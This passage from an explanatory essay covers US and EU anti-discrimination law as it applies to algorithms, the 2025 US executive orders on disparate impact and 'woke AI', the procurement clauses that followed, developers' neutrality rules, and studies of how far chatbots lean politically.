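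Lima and colleagues suggest that designers emphasise justice, rather than preference for a group, when presenting affirmative algorithms. That could be a fair way to explain the policy's purpose. But if a bank wins approval by playing down who gets priority, people will have approved a policy they do not understand, and the applicants it passes over will have good reason to feel deceived.

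## What laws and AI developers have chosen

American law has separate rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a company that uses an algorithm can have trouble obeying both.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans disparate treatment by employers. The Fair Housing Act bans it by landlords and mortgage lenders, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans it by all lenders.

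The rule against disparate impact dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. Far fewer Black workers than white workers qualified, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to how well people did the work. The Court ruled against the company without asking whether it had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. An employer whose hiring practice burdens one group more must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, a worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller gap.

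The lender in Bank Loan never looks at ethnicity, so it does not engage in disparate treatment. Its low approval rate for the minority might count as disparate impact, but the lender could reply that it has a business need to predict repayment and that its model does so accurately. A challenger would then have to find a model that predicted repayment about as well and approved more minority applicants. The disparate impact rule and the fair-lending programmes that lenders run to comply with it therefore serve the aim of avoiding bias.

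The two rules conflict because a company has to look at race to find and reduce a racial gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have defended only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer who trains a model, sees a racial gap and switches to another model may seem to be doing what New Haven did.

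The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that New Haven took something away from particular firefighters who had studied for the exam and passed it, whereas an employer who compares several models before using any of them takes nothing from anyone, because no applicant is entitled to a particular model. Kim thinks many steps that involve looking at race, such as checking whether the training data leave out a group, only remove bias and need no special justification. She also thinks the law allows lenders to search for less discriminatory models. A lower cutoff for one group is much harder to defend, and Title VII has explicitly banned separate cutoffs by race on employment tests since 1991. So an employer could not equalise true positive rates the way the bank in the invented lending example did, by approving some of the minority's middle band.

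### When the law allows a preference

Affirmative algorithms became legally riskier in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that preferring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited, and that the programmes had no clear end. But it recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that broke the law. Universities may also consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life.

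The ruling thus leaves more room for a reparative algorithm than for an affirmative one. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang had similarly advised designers to rely on the case law about government contracts rather than admissions. Under the contract cases, a city may favour minority-owned firms if it has evidence of discrimination in which it played a part, and the size of the preference must match the size of the wrong. An algorithm could help estimate both. This approach gives an ordinary bank little support, since the evidence in Bank Loan is about what schools and employers did. A bank with records of its own racially motivated refusals would have a better case.

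The 2023 ruling was about universities, but opponents of racial preferences have used other laws to challenge private programmes. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court relied on an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts.

In an unusual exception, the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have allowed lenders to offer "special purpose credit programs" to people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms, and to limit a program to members of one group. The bank in Bank Loan could have used one to lend more to the minority, openly and with a written plan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes these regulations, proposed to stop commercial lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide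 who qualifies for these programs.

### The order against disparate-impact liability

In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Its main argument is that such liability treats almost any gap in outcomes as evidence of discrimination, so employers balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The order resolves the conflict in *Ricci* by giving up the rule against disparate impact. The obvious objection is that a company like Duke Power could then keep a useless test that excluded people, as long as nobody could prove it intended to discriminate.

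A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order mainly changes what agencies enforce. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, complaints based only on disparate impact. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. In December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

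Workers can still sue under Title VII, and many states have their own laws. But an applicant rejected by an algorithm rarely knows how it scored anyone else, so it is hard to show a pattern of discrimination. Lenders reportedly comply mainly because examiners inspect them, so for them weaker enforcement may matter more than the fact that the statute is still in force.

Colorado, by contrast, passed an act on high-risk AI in 2024. In its original form, the act required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Its definition of discrimination excluded systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The act therefore required developers and users to avoid bias and permitted them to advance justice if they chose. Businesses strongly opposed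 the act, and in 2025 legislators delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

### European rules

European law has similar bans on what it calls direct and indirect discrimination, but it allows preferences more readily. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states take measures "to prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to racial or ethnic origin, and compensating for disadvantage is a social justice aim. The directive gives this permission only to states, so a private bank taking such measures would be safer if a national law allowed them.

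The European Court of Justice has worked out the limits on preferential treatment mostly in cases about sex and public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. An algorithm that added a fixed bonus to every woman's score would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*, unless someone reviewed the individual cases.

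The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mostly about avoiding bias. It classifies software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and providers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To do this they may need to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law normally protects, so Article 10 lets them use such data where "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

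Because the permission covers only bias, a bank could not rely on it to pick out applicants for preferential treatment.

### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments also influence AI through what they buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

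- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

The order's stated reason is that Americans will need reliable answers from AI, and that social agendas distort those answers. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which matches the complaints about Google's Gemini. According to the order, another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but would produce them for other races. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying at the time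 that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

The order's description of DEI combines several things. People with either aim could oppose two of them, suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex. A third is manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output. This is a mistake in a picture of a medieval pope, but in a picture of a doctor it is one of the choices that people with the two aims disagree about. The description also includes "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists use to explain real gaps, such as the lower spending on Black patients that skewed the hospital algorithm. A model that avoided these concepts might be less truthful about the causes of such a gap, but a model that assumed them without evidence would also fail the test of truth-seeking.

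Despite the ban, developers may intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers if the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives it. A company could in principle sell the government a model with an openly stated commitment to social justice, but few companies would risk it after the President called DEI an existential threat to reliable AI.

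The order is also narrower than its title suggests. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products. It applies only to language models, so it would not cover a government lender's credit-scoring model unless an agency chose to extend the principles.

### From the order to a contract

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. The memo repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

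- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of how the model, system or data work, including known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo suggests testing models with paired prompts on political topics. Vendors may have to disclose changes they made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo lapses after two years unless the office renews it.

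The memo sets no pass mark. An agency learns how a vendor tested its model and what the scores were, but must decide how much political lean is too much. Hickok (2026), on the website Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into contract terms. Its March draft asked contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems complied. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped this qualification, so contractors would have to ensure compliance.

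Companies objected that they could not promise this. Many firms that sell AI to the government did not develop the model and cannot retrain it. In Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, a contractors' coalition argues that firms in this position cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, supported the government's goal of adopting AI quickly but called the implementation of the principles infeasible. BSA's *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) recommends three changes:

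- require only commercially reasonable efforts;
- recognise that the developer and the government customer share responsibility;
- use widely available tests instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

These companies have a commercial interest in lighter obligations. But the last request would also benefit the public, since nobody outside the government can check a secret neutrality test for bias.

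The GSA dropped much of the language from its final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the reporter Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when it answers factual questions. The ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone. The clause keeps the truth-seeking principle but removes most of the neutrality principle from contractors' duties.

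The government can test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in the model's output. If the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor pays no more than 25 per cent of the order's value towards removing the system.

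The GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. The GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. Formal rulemaking has yet to follow, so the wording may change again.

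The Pentagon kept the original terms, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo dated 20 October 2026, one day after the GSA's clause took effect. The memo tells military buyers that compliance with the President's principles is mandatory, and provides templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the two terms into contracts. Buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same chatbot to a civilian agency and to the Army may therefore have to promise different things to each.

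### Neutral by what standard?

Four advocacy groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), objected to the March draft on more basic grounds. They argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality in technical terms, and that the draft contradicted itself by demanding unbiased models while naming a particular viewpoint, DEI, as disfavoured.

The charge of contradiction is strong, because a rule that singles out one side's ideas is not neutral if neutrality means not taking sides in political disputes. The government could reply that the words "such as" make DEI only an example, and that the principle covers dogmas of every kind. But the order gives no example from the right, and officials who have to apply a vague rule will look to its examples for guidance.

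People can measure neutrality once they have chosen a standard for it. If somebody asks a chatbot whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, the chatbot could give both sides equal space, support the penalty as most Americans do, or report what researchers have found about deterrence and leave the moral question open. An auditor could check for any of these, but an answer that meets one standard may violate another. Courts and journalists had the same difficulty in judging whether COMPAS was biased.

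The final clause does not remove this problem. Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who welcomes tests for bias but says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still considers the clause much better than the drafts, because it gives officials fewer opportunities to apply political pressure.

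### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish their own rules, which mostly favour even-handedness. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be fair to people across the political spectrum, to present balanced information on contested questions, and generally not to volunteer its opinions on divisive issues. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. The constitution includes fairness, justice, equality and the safety of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help with something potentially harmful.

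The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell ChatGPT to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda of its own. On contested topics, the model should explain the main positions as their supporters would. But it should plainly condemn violations of basic human rights, such as slavery. It should also apply the same principles to different demographic groups, unless a law, policy or instruction gives it a reason to take group membership into account.

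Neither document tells a model to favour groups wronged in the past. Both allow a customer to pursue justice within the law. A charity, for example, could instruct a model to give priority to applicants from a dispossessed community. The developers have therefore chosen something like bias avoidance as a default and left the justice aim to the people who use their models.

Both companies also test for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI reported testing its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to politically charged. The test looks for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. From a sample of real traffic, OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers in that sample had nothing to do with politics,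 so the estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

Anthropic uses paired prompts, much like the hiring audits that change only a name. A pair might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it, and a grader checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives these scores for models from 2025:

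| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it did not rank its own models first. The main limitation is that a paired test measures only whether a model will argue for whichever side the user picks. A model could do that perfectly and still take one side whenever a user asks an open question.

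### How far chatbots lean

In June 2026, The Washington Post gave several models more than two dozen open political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words and had no information about the user. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the newspaper put every question to each model five times and had another AI model classify the answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98 per cent of cases, and each chatbot's lean stayed about the same.

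The table combines Schaul's results with the percentages and model versions in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% gave only left-leaning arguments |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% gave only left-leaning arguments |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% gave both sides |
| Grok | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more often wholly left-leaning |
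| Gab's Arya | Left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones |

GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy, government health insurance for everyone and abolishing the electoral college. It gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Arya's result is the most surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built the model with "conservative principles". This suggests that a developer's stated values don't reliably predict what its model will say.

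OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that people seldom limit Claude to 30 words. Anthropic's objection is fair, since a model with so little space may drop the opposing view first. But the limit cannot explain the whole result, because Gemini fitted both sides into the same 30 words. With so few questions, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is about three answers, which is weak evidence of a real difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

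A study by the company Forum AI had partly different results. The company put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. The two results for Gemini are compatible, because a model that usually gives both sides can still lean left in the few answers where it doesn't. The results for Grok are harder to reconcile. They may differ because one set of questions was about policy and the other about news. Forum AI also found factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections, and in nearly 52 per cent of Grok's. These errors may harm voters more than the political lean does.

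An earlier Brookings study, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. It found that political pressure had changed little by then, with only Grok shifting noticeably with politics in Washington.

Most people appear to want Gemini's approach. The researchers who wrote the Post's questions had earlier shown answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to answers that agreed with their own party. But Gemini also gave both sides when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Gemini's answer met the standard of equal space but would probably violate OpenAI's rule about human rights.

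Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about", and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Many scholars add that a middle position is itself a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger. People who want AI to advance justice have good reason to make this argument when one side of a dispute denies a group's basic rights. The argument is less convincing in disputes over tax rates or the electoral college, where a chatbot that argued for one side would promote to a large audience a view that many reasonable people reject.

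OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that users should be able to adjust a chatbot to their own values, because "neutral" means different things to different people. The President's order allows this, since it permits judgments that the user has asked for. Such a setting would suit someone who wants help with an essay on taxes. It would be less useful to a federal agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions, because the agency would have to choose one setting for everybody.
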